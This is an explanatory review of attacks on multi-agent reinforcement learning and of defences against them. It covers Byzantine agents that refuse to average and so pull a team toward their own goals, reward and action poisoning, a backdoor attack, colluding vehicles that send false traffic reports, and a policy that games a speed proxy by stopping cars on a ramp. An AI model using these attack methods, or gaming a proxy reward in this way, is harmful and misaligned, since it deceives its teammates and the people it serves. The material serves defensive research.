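- With a resource worth 3.25 a quarter of the time and 0.25 otherwise, contesting a jackpot at $c = 0.9$ pays only about 0.16. The factor at that waste level was 4.05.
- When the richest claimer takes whatever survives a contest, the worst-off agent gains nothing by contesting. The factor was about 5.5, close to the maximum of 6.

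### Did larger coalitions do worse?

In the coalition-size test mentioned earlier, Savcı trained a team of six with up to four defectors, then audited it against one, two and three free-riders that shared one policy. The factor was highest for a lone free-rider.

| Defectors | Maximum factor | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.7$ | $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.60 |
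| Two | 3 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Three | 2 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Part of the fall comes from how the factor is defined. It can't exceed $N/n_{\text{def}}$, because a group that takes everything still has to divide it among its members. At a waste of 0.3, the lone defector took 20.3 percent of the total, the pair took 37 percent, and the trio took 53.5 percent. These were 3.7, 3.7 and 3.5 points above their fair shares, so each larger coalition gained about as much as a group as the lone defector did.

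At a waste of 0.9, the defectors' advantage really does fall as the coalition grows. The lone defector took 10 points more than its fair share, the pair took 1.7 more, and the trio took nothing extra. The defectors probably interfered with each other, since two that claim at the same step get 0.05 each, when one claiming alone could have had the whole unit. Claiming together also lets the team retaliate without reducing the total. Once two agents have claimed, the waste has already occurred, so a cooperator that also claims takes a third of what remains.

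A better-organised pair would take turns, with one member claiming at each step. The pair could then collect as much as a lone free-rider, while each member claimed only half as often. The cooperators might respond more slowly, because their policy relies partly on how often each agent has claimed. Two copies of the same policy could in principle learn to take turns, because they can observe which of them has less, but the results contain no evidence that they did.

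The test also had no scripted coalitions, even though the single scripted defector had taken a much larger share than the learned one at high waste. A scripted pair that alternates would be easy to write and take little compute to run. Until someone tries it, the finding applies only to groups that learned together in this game and collided, and it is weak evidence about coalitions that plan.

### One free-rider in a large team

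A policy trained on six agents can run in a larger team because it applies the same calculation to every agent. Savcı tested this on teams of up to 48 agents. When one agent in six defected, the policy performed well, and at a waste of 0.9 the factor fell from 2.5 with six agents to 1.5 with 48. The maximum stays at 6 in this comparison, so the measure doesn't explain the fall.

A lone free-rider was much harder to handle because it is one of 48 agents and barely changes any average the policy calculates. At a waste of 0.9, the cooperators hardly responded for about the first 30 steps.

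If the team takes $L$ steps to notice the free-rider and contests every step after that, the paper estimates the factor as

$$\rho \approx \frac{NL}{L + (T-L)(1-c)},$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode. For 48 agents, a delay of five steps, 100 steps in all and a waste of 0.9:

$$\rho \approx \frac{48 \times 5}{5 + 95 \times 0.1} = \frac{240}{14.5} \approx 16.6.$$

The free-rider takes five units before anyone responds, which is more than a third of the total because the other 95 steps yield only 9.5 units. Even a one-step delay gives a factor of 4.4.

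The numerator leaves out the free-rider's share of the contested units. If the free-rider keeps claiming and all 47 cooperators contest, its share adds 0.2 units and the factor rises to 17.2. If only one cooperator contests at a time, the free-rider's share adds 4.75 units instead, and the factor rises to 32.3.

Free-riders also gain more, relative to a fair share, in a large team. With 48 agents a fair share is 2.1 units, and a free-rider with five uncontested steps more than doubles it. In a team of six, where a fair share is 16.7 units, five steps would not be nearly enough. The same delay that deters a defector in a small team can therefore leave it better off in a large one.

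Savcı sped up detection by adding an input that shows who claimed at the previous step, and a part of the network that responds to the most suspicious agent instead of the average. With both changes, the factor for 48 agents fell from 20.2 to 6.9. But the results for large teams vary a good deal. A policy trained on six agents and tested on 24 had a factor of 8.8 in one of the paper's experiments and 4.5 in another.

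### A central allocator

Designers can also change the rules so that free-riding no longer works. The need-based allocator in Savcı's comparison gives each unit to whichever agent has the least. It wastes nothing, and within the game it resists coalitions of any size because claims don't affect who gets the resource.

This protection depends on the allocator having accurate information about what each agent has. In the game it reads the true totals, but a real allocator would often have to rely on the agents' own reports, and a coalition could exaggerate its needs. Central allocation also makes the system depend on a single unit, which decentralised control avoids.

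Some allocation rules limit what a coalition can gain by lying. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) studies a version of max-min fairness, which raises the smallest allocations first, for users whose demands change over time. It proves that colluding users cannot gain by reporting more demand than they have. Under-reporting needs a separate analysis, because a rule that favours users who have received little so far might reward a group for asking for less now to get priority later.

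### A mediator that agents can refuse

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) proposes a less intrusive arrangement, in which a mediator acts only for agents that choose to delegate their decisions to it. The mediator trains alongside the agents and can behave differently depending on which of them have delegated.

Their main example is a public good game in which each of three agents can contribute one unit. The game doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, each agent gains 1. If only two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. Selfish learners end up contributing nothing, so nobody gains anything.

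A naive mediator maximises the total return of the agents that have delegated, so it contributes for them whenever there are at least two. The third agent then gets a higher return by staying out (4/3) than by delegating (1). To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints. An agent that delegates must do at least as well as it would outside, and an agent outside must do no better than it would by delegating.

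The best mediator that satisfies both constraints always contributes when all three agents delegate, but when only two do, it contributes for each with probability 0.75. The agent that stays out then has an expected payoff of $0.75 \times 4/3 = 1$, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator contributed with a similar probability, 0.774, when two agents delegated.

The difference between the naive and constrained mediators was larger in bigger groups. On a scale where 1 is full cooperation, the naive mediator scored 0.652 with three agents but almost zero with 10 or 25. The constrained mediator scored 0.891 with three agents, 0.827 with 10 and 0.817 with 25.

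This is another case of deterrence. If one of the three agents stays out whatever the consequences, it still gets 1, but the other two fall from 1 to 0.25 each, and the total falls from 3 to 1.5.

A mediator has other drawbacks. It needs central control while the system runs, so that no agent can pretend to delegate and then act for itself. It also works best when agents cannot leave quickly. In a ten-turn version of the game with three agents, the constrained mediator scored 0.478 when the agents could decide each turn whether to delegate and 0.986 when their decision was binding for all ten turns. Keeping every agent willing to delegate can also lower the total reward. In a game where the highest total of 5 required one agent to give up everything, the best total that both agents would accept was 4.5, and the trained mediator reached about 4.35.

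Ivanov and colleagues leave protection against coalitions to future work because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents, exceeding 33 million for 25 agents. In the three-agent game, the ideal mediator does resist pairs. Two agents that delegate to it earn 2 in total. If both leave, they earn at most 2/3 in total, because the mediator won't contribute for the agent that remains. If only one of them leaves, they earn 1.25 in total. But the training constraints consider only one agent leaving at a time, so a learned mediator isn't guaranteed to resist groups in general.

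Theory suggests that stronger protection is possible in some settings. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, shows that a natural class of mediators, which choose routes for agents, can achieve fair and efficient outcomes that are stable against coalitions. These mediators follow designed rules rather than learned ones.

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) points out that messages between the agents can't replace a trusted mediator if the original plan would fail once coalition members could talk to one another. Designers would therefore have to test the plan with coalition members able to communicate privately, even if the mediator normally prevents this.

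## Coalitions that bias the team while it is still learning

Most of the attackers described so far faced teammates that had finished training. A coalition that takes part in training can also change what its teammates learn, and they may keep serving its goal after training ends. The risk is greatest when there is no central trainer, because the agents rely on one another's messages to find out what the team should maximise.

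### Estimating a reward that nobody sees

In consensus-based learning, each agent receives only its own private reward, and the team's goal is to maximise the average of all these rewards. This could suit traffic signals that belong to different towns, each unwilling to share its data. No agent ever observes the average, so each one estimates it. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied an algorithm in which every agent keeps two estimates, one of the team's average reward and one of the team's expected future return. At each step, an agent does the following:

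1. It acts and receives its private reward.
2. It adjusts the parameters of both estimates to fit that reward better.
3. It sends the adjusted parameters to its neighbours.
4. It replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

For the parameters $v^i$ of agent $i$'s return estimate $V$, steps 2 and 4 are

$$\tilde{v}^i = v^i + \alpha\, \delta^i\, \nabla V(s; v^i), \qquad v^i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\, \tilde{v}^j.$$

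Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\delta^i$ is the gap between what agent $i$ expected and what it then observed, and the weights $c_{ij}$ add up to 1. The agent uses both estimates to train its policy, so it favours actions that seem good for the whole team. If every agent follows the steps, the averaging spreads information about each private reward through the network, and the agents end up with the same parameters.

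The method requires every agent to observe the full state of the environment, which a traffic signal with only its own detectors could not do. Agents also cannot check a neighbour's parameters against that neighbour's actual rewards.

### An agent that refuses to average

In the attack that Figura and colleagues analysed, one agent carries out the first three steps and skips the fourth, so it influences its neighbours but they don't influence it.

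Suppose five agents, all connected to one another, are estimating their average reward in a single situation. Agent 1's private reward is 10 and the others' are 0, so the average is 2. If each agent takes the plain average of all five estimates, they agree on 2 after one round. If agent 1 instead keeps sending 10, the others' estimates go from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to 10 each round. Their own rewards pull them back only weakly. If each of the four moves its estimate 1 percent of the way towards its own reward before averaging, they settle at about 9.6.

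In the proof, the step sizes shrink towards zero, so the remaining gap disappears as well:

1. The adversary never averages, so its estimates depend only on its own reward and converge to the best fit to that reward.
2. The other agents keep averaging, so the differences between all the agents' estimates vanish.
3. Everyone therefore adopts the adversary's estimates. The policies, which change more slowly, converge to a local optimum of the adversary's objective.

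The adversary can also train on a made-up reward, which lets it choose the goal the team adopts. The proof assumes exactly one adversary with a fixed objective, linear models for both estimates, bounded rewards and a network that is connected on average.

A coalition whose members all send the same parameters would have the same effect sooner. In the five-agent example, a coalition of two would close two-fifths of the gap each round. But a single agent is enough, so limiting coalition size would not protect this algorithm.

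Figura and colleagues simulated five agents on a six-by-six grid. Each agent had to reach its own target, and its reward fell with its distance from the target and with each collision. After 200 training episodes without an adversary, all five reached their targets. When one of the agents was an adversary, only that agent reached its target. The adversary's policy was near-optimal in both cases, so it gained little from an attack that greatly harmed its teammates. The agents used neural networks, which the proof does not cover, and the paper reports results for only this task.

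### Trimmed averaging

In the standard defence, each agent discards the most extreme values before averaging. Suppose an agent collects the estimates 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 30 and 30, where both 30s come from attackers. The plain average is 12.3. If the agent drops the two highest and two lowest values, the average of the remaining three is 5.7, close to the honest agents' average of 5.2.

If a third agent joins the attack, the values might be 4, 5, 5, 6, 30, 30 and 30. The same rule leaves 5, 6 and 30, which average 13.7. A defence sized for two attackers fails abruptly against three because one false value now survives the trimming, however large it is.

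Two attackers can still raise the result to 5.7 by sending very high values, or lower it to 4.7 by sending very low ones. Trimming keeps the result within the range of the honest values but does not recover their average.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) showed that when agents exchange several parameters, trimming can even fail to keep the estimated reward within the range of the honest agents' rewards. In the paper's example, three honest agents estimate a reward that depends on whether the state $s$ is 0 or 1. Agent $i$ receives $i - 4s$, so the average is $2 - 4s$, and the agents fit it with an intercept and a slope. An attacker always sends an intercept of 5 and a slope of $-10$. The agents trim the two parameters separately, so the attacker can push the intercept up and the slope down at the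 same time. Their estimate for state 0 rises above 3, the highest reward any of them receives there.

The remedy is to trim one meaningful number instead of each parameter. The agents' linear models use the same features, so an honest update can move the parameters in only one direction at each step. The length of that move shows how far the sender's reward was from its estimate. Agent $i$ recovers neighbour $j$'s error from the parameters $\tilde{\lambda}^j$ that $j$ sent:

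$$\epsilon^{ij} = \frac{f^{\top}(\tilde{\lambda}^j - \lambda^i)}{\alpha \lVert f \rVert^2},$$

where $f$ lists the features of the current situation and $\lambda^i$ is agent $i$'s own parameters. The formula is exact once the agents agree. Suppose they all hold the correct values, $(2, -4)$, the step size is 0.05 and the state is 0, so that $f = (1, 0)$. Agent 3 receives a reward of 3 and sends $(2.05, -4)$, which the formula reads as an error of 1. The attacker's $(5, -10)$ reads as an error of 60. In state 1, where $f = (1, 1)$, it reads as $-30$. Both stand out, and the other agents discard them.

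Each agent drops up to $H$ errors above its own and up to $H$ below it, where $H$ is the largest number of attackers the defence must handle. With neural networks, the method applies the formula only to the last layer and trims each parameter in the earlier layers separately, so some of the original weakness may remain there.

### What the defence requires

The theory allows for Byzantine agents, which may act as they like and send different false messages to different neighbours. It therefore covers coalitions, however well they coordinate, provided that three conditions hold:

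- The network contains at most $H$ Byzantine agents.
- The network is $(2H+1)$-robust. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must have a member with at least $2H+1$ neighbours outside its own group.
- The Byzantine agents' policies eventually stop changing.

The second condition is hard to meet. In a five-by-five grid where signals communicate only with adjacent signals, each signal in any two separate two-by-two blocks has at most two neighbours outside its own block. Protection against even one attacker ($H = 1$) requires three, so the grid fails the condition. Adding links helps, but only up to a point. A network in which all $n$ agents are connected to one another is $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, so it needs nine agents to withstand two attackers, and 25 fully connected signals could withstand at most six.

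If the conditions hold, the honest agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum for their own average reward, given whatever the attackers do. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ. If all the honest agents receive the same reward and each observes it for itself, the errors in their estimates disappear, and false messages can no longer distort what they learn. In the trimming example, if the five honest values were all 5, dropping the two highest and the two lowest would leave exactly 5. Attackers can still do damage through their actions, such as blocking a road.

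Figura, Lin and colleagues tested the neural-network version with five agents on a six-by-six grid, averaging five training runs for each case. They compared no trimming ($H = 0$) with trimming for one attacker ($H = 1$):

| Fifth agent | No trimming | Trimming for one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Greedy: ignores others' parameters | Team serves the greedy agent's goal | Team learns its own goal |
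| Faulty: always sends the same parameters | Team does poorly | Team learns its own goal |
| Strategic: trains the team to do badly | Team's returns driven down | Team learns its own goal |

Trimming barely reduced performance when everyone cooperated. The defence also worked even though the attacker kept changing its policy, a case the theory does not cover. However, no test included more than one attacker or a coalition larger than the defence was built for.

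### Where the bounds stand in 2026

Two papers from 2026 describe the limits of current guarantees. In April, Lee and Panagou (2026) noted in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* that agents generally cannot calculate the honest members' average reward exactly when some members are Byzantine. For example, when rewards are private, an agent that reports 30 may be lying or may be honest with an unusual reward, so a rule that always keeps or always discards the report will be wrong in one of these cases.

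Trimming also makes information flow unevenly. One agent may keep its neighbour's value while the neighbour discards that agent's value, so some agents' rewards count for more than others'.

In September, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) proved a stronger result for a weaker attacker. All the agents are honest, but an attacker can alter or drop up to $F$ of the messages between them at each step. Every agent sends its parameters to its neighbours and then passes on what it received from them. Each agent therefore gets several copies of a message by different routes, and accepts it only if enough copies match.

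If one message is corrupted per step ($F = 1$) and two agents have three routes between them, counting a direct link and each neighbour they share, at least two correct copies of a message arrive. A forgery can appear only once, so the receiver accepts any message with two matching copies. Every pair of agents must have either no routes or at least three, and the pairs with routes must connect the whole network. Under these conditions, and with linear models, the estimates converge to the same values they would have reached without an attack.

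The traffic grid also fails this condition, because no two signals have more than two such routes. One design that meets it links three hub signals to each other and to every other signal. For 25 signals, this takes 69 links, compared with 40 in the grid. An operator can check this condition in time that grows with the cube of the number of agents, but checking the robustness condition for trimming is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known for networks in general.

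Lee and Panagou tested the method on ten simulated agents that had to form a circle, with one or two corrupted messages per step. The method matched the reward of a team under no attack, while trimmed averaging and the projection method of Figura, Lin and colleagues earned less. The networks met the robustness condition that those methods need, so the comparison was fair to them in that respect.

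This result does not extend to coalitions. A coalition member can send the same false parameters to every neighbour, so all the copies match. If it also refuses to average, it should be able to pull the network towards its own goal, as in the original attack. Against agents that lie about their own estimates, the fully decentralised methods that Lee and Panagou review guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood, whose size is generally hard to calculate. Some other methods avoid the robustness condition but need a trusted central coordinator. Another, based on the geometric median, assumes attackers do not collude and has no convergence guarantee.

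### Poisoned rewards and actions

An attacker outside the team can also bias training by corrupting the experience that agents learn from. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker that can change rewards before the agents receive them, or actions before they take effect. The attacker tries to steer every agent to a chosen policy, or to maximise a reward it has chosen, with as few changes as possible. The paper shows that changing only rewards or only actions has limits, and then introduces an attack that changes both.

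Attackers can save effort by treating the learners as a group. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which covers agents that learn from a fixed record of past play, gives an example with two agents and two actions:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent gets one more unit of reward from action 1 than from action 2, whatever the other does, so an attacker who wants both to play action 1 doesn't need to change anything. But an attacker who looks at each agent separately sees rewards of 3 and 1 for action 1, and 2 and 0 for action 2. Because these ranges overlap, this attacker would alter rewards unnecessarily.

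An attacker may need access to only one agent to bias what the whole team learns. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* examines strongly monotone games, a class of games with a single equilibrium, in which players learn only from the payoffs they observe. By corrupting one player's payoffs, an attacker can make any learning algorithm that would otherwise reach the equilibrium settle somewhere else. The total corruption required grows more slowly than the number of training rounds, so the average per round falls as training gets longer. If the total grew with the square root of the number of rounds, for instance, the average would be 0.01 units per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million. For the two algorithms analysed in detail, the paper also reports that faster convergence makes an algorithm more vulnerable. The games studied are not necessarily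 teams with a shared reward, so the result suggests a risk to cooperative training but does not measure it.

Small changes may also escape notice. *Model and Method* describes an attack that interferes with how actions are sampled during training, but so slightly that the other agents cannot detect it. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) attack cooperative teams with a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. An audit of the finished team could miss the backdoor if the trigger never appeared during testing.

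## Traffic control: colluding vehicles, false data and selfish fleets

A driver who wants a green light doesn't need to poison a signal's training or take over its controller. If the signal counts traffic from messages that vehicles send, the driver can simply lie to it. Traffic networks therefore have to withstand coalitions of road users as well as coalitions of agents. Three groups might try to gain at everyone else's expense:

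- Drivers whose vehicles send false reports, so that the lights change in their favour.
- A company that chooses routes for a whole fleet and sends each car wherever suits the fleet.
- Signal controllers in one district that keep their own streets clear by holding traffic back in the next.

Strictly speaking, only the district's signals would be a coalition, because they belong to the trained team. The drivers and the fleet are users the team serves. Researchers have simulated deceptive vehicles and, to a lesser extent, fleets. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of a coalition of signal controllers.

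### Thirty colluding cars in Monaco

In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), Qu, Tang and Ma measured how much time a group of drivers could save by coordinating false reports. They trained the 30 signals in a simulated Monaco network with MA2C, then froze the signals' policies. The coalition was 30 vehicles chosen at random from the 493 on the road. Honest vehicles each report themselves as one vehicle, but a colluder could report any number from zero to ten, which might be possible for a driver who holds several digital certificates.

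The attack system, CollusionVeh, trains the colluders as a cooperative team with a shared reward of its own:

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{|C_t|} \sum_{i \in C_t} \left(w_{i,t} - w_{i,t-\tau}\right).$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of colluders still on the road, $w_{i,t}$ is the total time colluder $i$ has waited so far, and $\tau$ is the time since the last decision. If three colluders have waited 5, 1 and 0 seconds since the last decision, each receives a reward of $-2$.

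Each colluder observes the time, its next junction, and how many vehicles and fellow colluders are approaching that junction in each lane, but not the signals' policies. A network shared by all the colluders summarises this information, and each vehicle's own network interprets the summary for its route. Colluders approaching the same junction also exchange messages, because those on crossing roads need opposite lights. Training took a million steps, or more than 3,000 simulated episodes.

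The table gives average times in seconds over five random groups of colluders.

| What the colluders report | Colluders' travel time | Colluders' waiting time | Others' travel time | Others' waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle (honest) | 83.26 | 15.33 | 121.84 | 25.31 |
| Always five | 72.49 | 4.60 | 131.20 | 34.51 |
| A random number | 70.99 | 3.11 | 131.04 | 34.69 |
| Always ten | 69.84 | 1.95 | 134.58 | 37.59 |
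| Learned separately, without messages | 69.55 | 1.68 | 130.01 | 32.86 |
| CollusionVeh | 69.07 | 1.15 | 138.10 | 40.93 |

The colluders hardly ever had to wait, and everyone else paid for it. Multiplying the average changes by the number of vehicles gives the social cost:

$$30 \times (83.26 - 69.07) \approx 426 \text{ seconds saved}, \qquad 463 \times (138.10 - 121.84) \approx 7{,}528 \text{ seconds lost}.$$

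For every second the colluders saved, other drivers lost about 18. Averaged over all 493 vehicles, a trip took 12 percent longer.

The colluders' gain is much better established than the harm to others. Colluders saved between 10.5 and 19 seconds per trip in all five runs. The other drivers lost between 9 and 28 seconds in four runs and saved almost 4 in the fifth, and their travel time had a standard deviation of 13.66 seconds across the runs. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for their average loss is about zero to 33 seconds, so the true ratio could be far from 18 to 1. A false report can accidentally help other drivers because the trained signals are not optimal, so it sometimes switches a signal to a better phase.

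### What coordination added

Colluders could get most of the gain without learning. Those that always reported ten vehicles got 95 percent of CollusionVeh's saving in travel time, and those that reported random numbers got 86 percent. CollusionVeh cut waiting time by only 0.8 seconds per trip compared with always reporting ten, though Qu and colleagues emphasise that this is a 41 percent reduction.

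The colluders that learned separately got 97 percent of the saving. They are not a perfect control for coordination, since they still trained on the group's reward and had access to the other colluders' positions. But the comparison suggests that planning together saved about an extra half second per vehicle. The signals were vulnerable because they accepted whatever number a vehicle reported.

The saving per vehicle also fell as the coalition grew, from 19.0 seconds with five colluders to 13.9 with 30, although the total saving rose from 95 to 416 seconds. Qu and colleagues conclude that a larger group reduces each member's gain, and they repeat this in the journal version, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems*.

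Their detailed results suggest another explanation. When every vehicle reported honestly, the first five colluders waited 20 seconds each, while the full group of 30 waited an average of 14.8. With CollusionVeh, both groups waited about one second. Collusion therefore removed nearly all the waiting in both groups, and the vehicles that joined later had less to remove. Competition for green lights would presumably matter in a much larger coalition, but 30 vehicles were only 6 percent of the traffic. This test also used a single random seed.

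None of these experiments retrained the signals. If the signals had kept learning among colluders, they might have learned to give the reported numbers less weight.

### Later attacks with false data

A single false reporter can seriously delay traffic at a junction. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, October 2026) simulates a real junction in Cologne with a trained controller that relies on reported queues and waiting times. The attacker can see and exaggerate only the traffic on its own approach. Over eight traffic seeds, the attack raised the average wait from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds.

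The attack mainly delayed other drivers. Waiting time fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's approach but rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three. The controller had increased the attacker's share of green time from 46 to 66 percent. The attacker's approach could hardly have gained more, because drivers there already waited very little.

As in Monaco, the attacker's skill made little difference. A rule that always reported the largest permitted queue raised the average wait to 17.5 seconds, slightly more than the trained attack did. Saleh and colleagues also attacked five other controllers trained in the same way. On average, the wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, so the controller they examined most closely was one of the more vulnerable.

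Even so, the deceived controller did better than a fixed timetable, which gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds in the same scenario. An attack twice as large raised the controller's average to 27.2 seconds, so replacing it with a timetable would still have made drivers wait longer. That may not be true at other junctions or under larger attacks.

Newer sensing systems could let one false vehicle have a larger effect. In cooperative perception, vehicles report their own positions and the traffic their sensors detect around them. Feng, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, trained an attacker that adds one fake vehicle along with the traffic it claims to have detected. The attack increased average delay at a learning-based signal by 62.5 percent. According to the project's poster (Li, Zhu and Feng, 2025),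 the attacker was rewarded for total delay and penalized for each invented vehicle.

Few of these studies test what several false reporters gain by coordinating. *Collaborative Attack Sequence Generation Model Based on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) compared an attack by several vehicles with an attack by one in the traffic simulator VISSIM. The group caused 15 percent more delay and had a 40 percent lower "attack ratio", which the paper treats as a sign that the attack is harder to notice. The comparison did not include an uncoordinated group of the same size, so it can't show whether coordination caused the difference.

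An attacker can also save effort by attacking only at selected moments. *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System* (2024) reports that altering what jointly trained signals observe in a limited number of critical states significantly reduces their performance. Saleh and colleagues adapted the paper's timing rule to their junction in Cologne, where it triggered an attack on only 4 percent of steps and left the average wait unchanged. They caution that the rule would need adjusting for each new setting.

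Most of these attackers were trained to cause delay, so the results are better evidence of how much they can disrupt traffic than of whether they gain from it. CollusionVeh is still the clearest test of whether a group of road users would benefit from lying.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Qu and colleagues propose several remedies but test none of them. The main one is strict certification, so that each vehicle can report itself only once. This addresses the cause, but it would have to prevent nearly all false identities. In one run, colluders that could each pose as at most three vehicles still saved 8.6 seconds per trip, compared with 13.9 seconds when the limit was ten. Certification may also conflict with drivers' privacy. As Saleh and colleagues point out, an attacker with stolen credentials can send false reports that pass every cryptographic check.

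Qu and colleagues' second suggestion is to update the signals' policies often. Colluders needed about 1,000 episodes to learn an effective attack, which they estimate would take at least a year on real streets. But colluders that always report ten vehicles don't need to learn anything, so a new policy would stop them only if it relied less on their reports than the old one did.

The paper also recommends detecting anomalies as they happen and training traffic signals to tolerate false data. A camera or a detector in the road could reveal that ten reported cars are really one. *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold* includes a defence that builds tolerance to false data by training signals on a few altered observations, chosen to be as harmful as possible.

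There is some evidence that mitigation can help against coordinated false identities. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq, 2020) used traffic data from Montréal to simulate vehicles with forged identities that tried to mislead a network of adaptive signals. The paper's mitigation reduced the time lost at the attacked intersections by about 48.9 percent.

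Training traffic signals jointly may also help. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning-Based Signal Planning for Resisting Congestion Attack in Green Transportation* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compared jointly trained signals with an existing method that plans for each intersection separately. The joint signals reduced total delay relative to that method by up to 44 percent in normal traffic and by up to 64 percent during an attack meant to cause congestion. These figures don't measure how much the attack increased delay under the joint signals.

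Another approach is to change the rules to remove the incentive to lie. In *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (2018), Sayin, Lin and colleagues designed a mechanism for connected vehicles that ask an intersection manager for a time to cross. The manager serves them in order, and no vehicle benefits from misreporting its passing time. Their analysis assumes that each vehicle acts for itself, so a group might still gain by misreporting together, just as the pair in the three-agent game gained where a single agent could not.

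### Blocking the ramp to raise the score

Vehicles can also harm traffic without sending false data, if their reward is wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulates cars merging from a ramp onto a busy highway. A trained policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars, while the rest follow a standard model of human driving. The designers want short commutes and smooth driving, but the policy's proxy reward uses average speed in place of commute time.

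Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp and never merged. The average speed rose because the cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the average commute time also rose because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

An invented example shows how both averages can rise. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go:

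| | Highway cars | Ramp cars | Average speed | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp cars merge | 20 m/s, 50 s | 20 m/s, 50 s | 20.0 m/s | 50 s |
| Ramp cars stay stopped | 25 m/s, 40 s | 0 m/s, 300 s so far | 22.7 m/s | 64 s |

A stopped car lowers the average speed by at most its own small share, but its trip time keeps growing while it waits.

The policy switched abruptly from merging to blocking once its neural network passed a certain size, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They tested four flawed rewards in traffic tasks, and with three of them, larger networks did worse on the true objective. One of the three measured speed only near the merge, much as a city might monitor its highways but not the side streets where the traffic ends up.

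The merging task is an example of a flawed proxy reward, not betrayal, because one policy drives all the autonomous cars and none of them pursues a private goal. A self-interested coalition would not behave this way, since the main victims are the cars' own passengers. The task does show how jointly controlled vehicles can raise a shared score by having a few of them wait indefinitely.

Later researchers have used the same task to test remedies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that average speed is a reasonable measure as long as people drive normally, because faster traffic then tends to mean shorter commutes. The relationship breaks down when a policy creates situations that normal driving rarely does. They therefore subtract a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,

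$$\chi^2 = \sum_{x} \frac{\left(\mu_{\text{new}}(x) - \mu_{\text{base}}(x)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(x)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{new}}(x)$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}(x)$ are how often situation $x$ occurs under the new policy and under a model of human driving.

The division makes the penalty larger when a policy makes a rare situation more common. If cars normally stand still on the ramp 1 percent of the time and the new policy raises this to 20 percent, the divergence is about 3.6. Raising a common situation from 40 to 59 percent, also an increase of 19 percentage points, gives a divergence of only 0.15. With this penalty, the trained policies did better on the true reward than the human-driving model. The method needs a reasonable model of normal behaviour to start from.

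*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes a written description of what the designers of such a system might want. Under that description, an autonomous car may wait briefly on the ramp if that prevents a jam, but no cars should be left stuck. The flaw is easy to miss because blocking the ramp is an extreme version of the brief wait that the designers would accept.

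### Fleets that choose routes together

A company that controls many cars can gain by sending some of them on slower routes to reduce congestion for the rest. Suppose ten fleet cars use road A and ten human drivers use road B. Road A takes one minute per car on it, and road B takes five minutes plus half a minute per car. Both trips take ten minutes, and any car that switched roads alone would take longer.

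Now the fleet moves three of its cars from A to B:

1. Seven cars remain on A, so the trip takes 7 minutes.
2. Thirteen cars are on B, so the trip takes $5 + 13 \times 0.5 = 11.5$ minutes.
3. The fleet's average falls to $(7 \times 7 + 3 \times 11.5)/10 = 8.35$ minutes, while the human drivers' average rises to 11.5.

None of the three cars would have moved for its own benefit, so this gain requires joint control. The gain also depends on the human drivers keeping to their current routes. If three of them noticed that A was now faster and switched to it, every trip would take 10 minutes again.

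*Social impact of CAVs*, a 2024 study, simulated fleets alongside human drivers who learn from experience. It found that a fleet that minimises its own total travel time can leave the human drivers worse off, even when the fleet makes up a modest share of traffic. A malicious fleet made conditions worse for everyone, while an altruistic one could bring human drivers large benefits.

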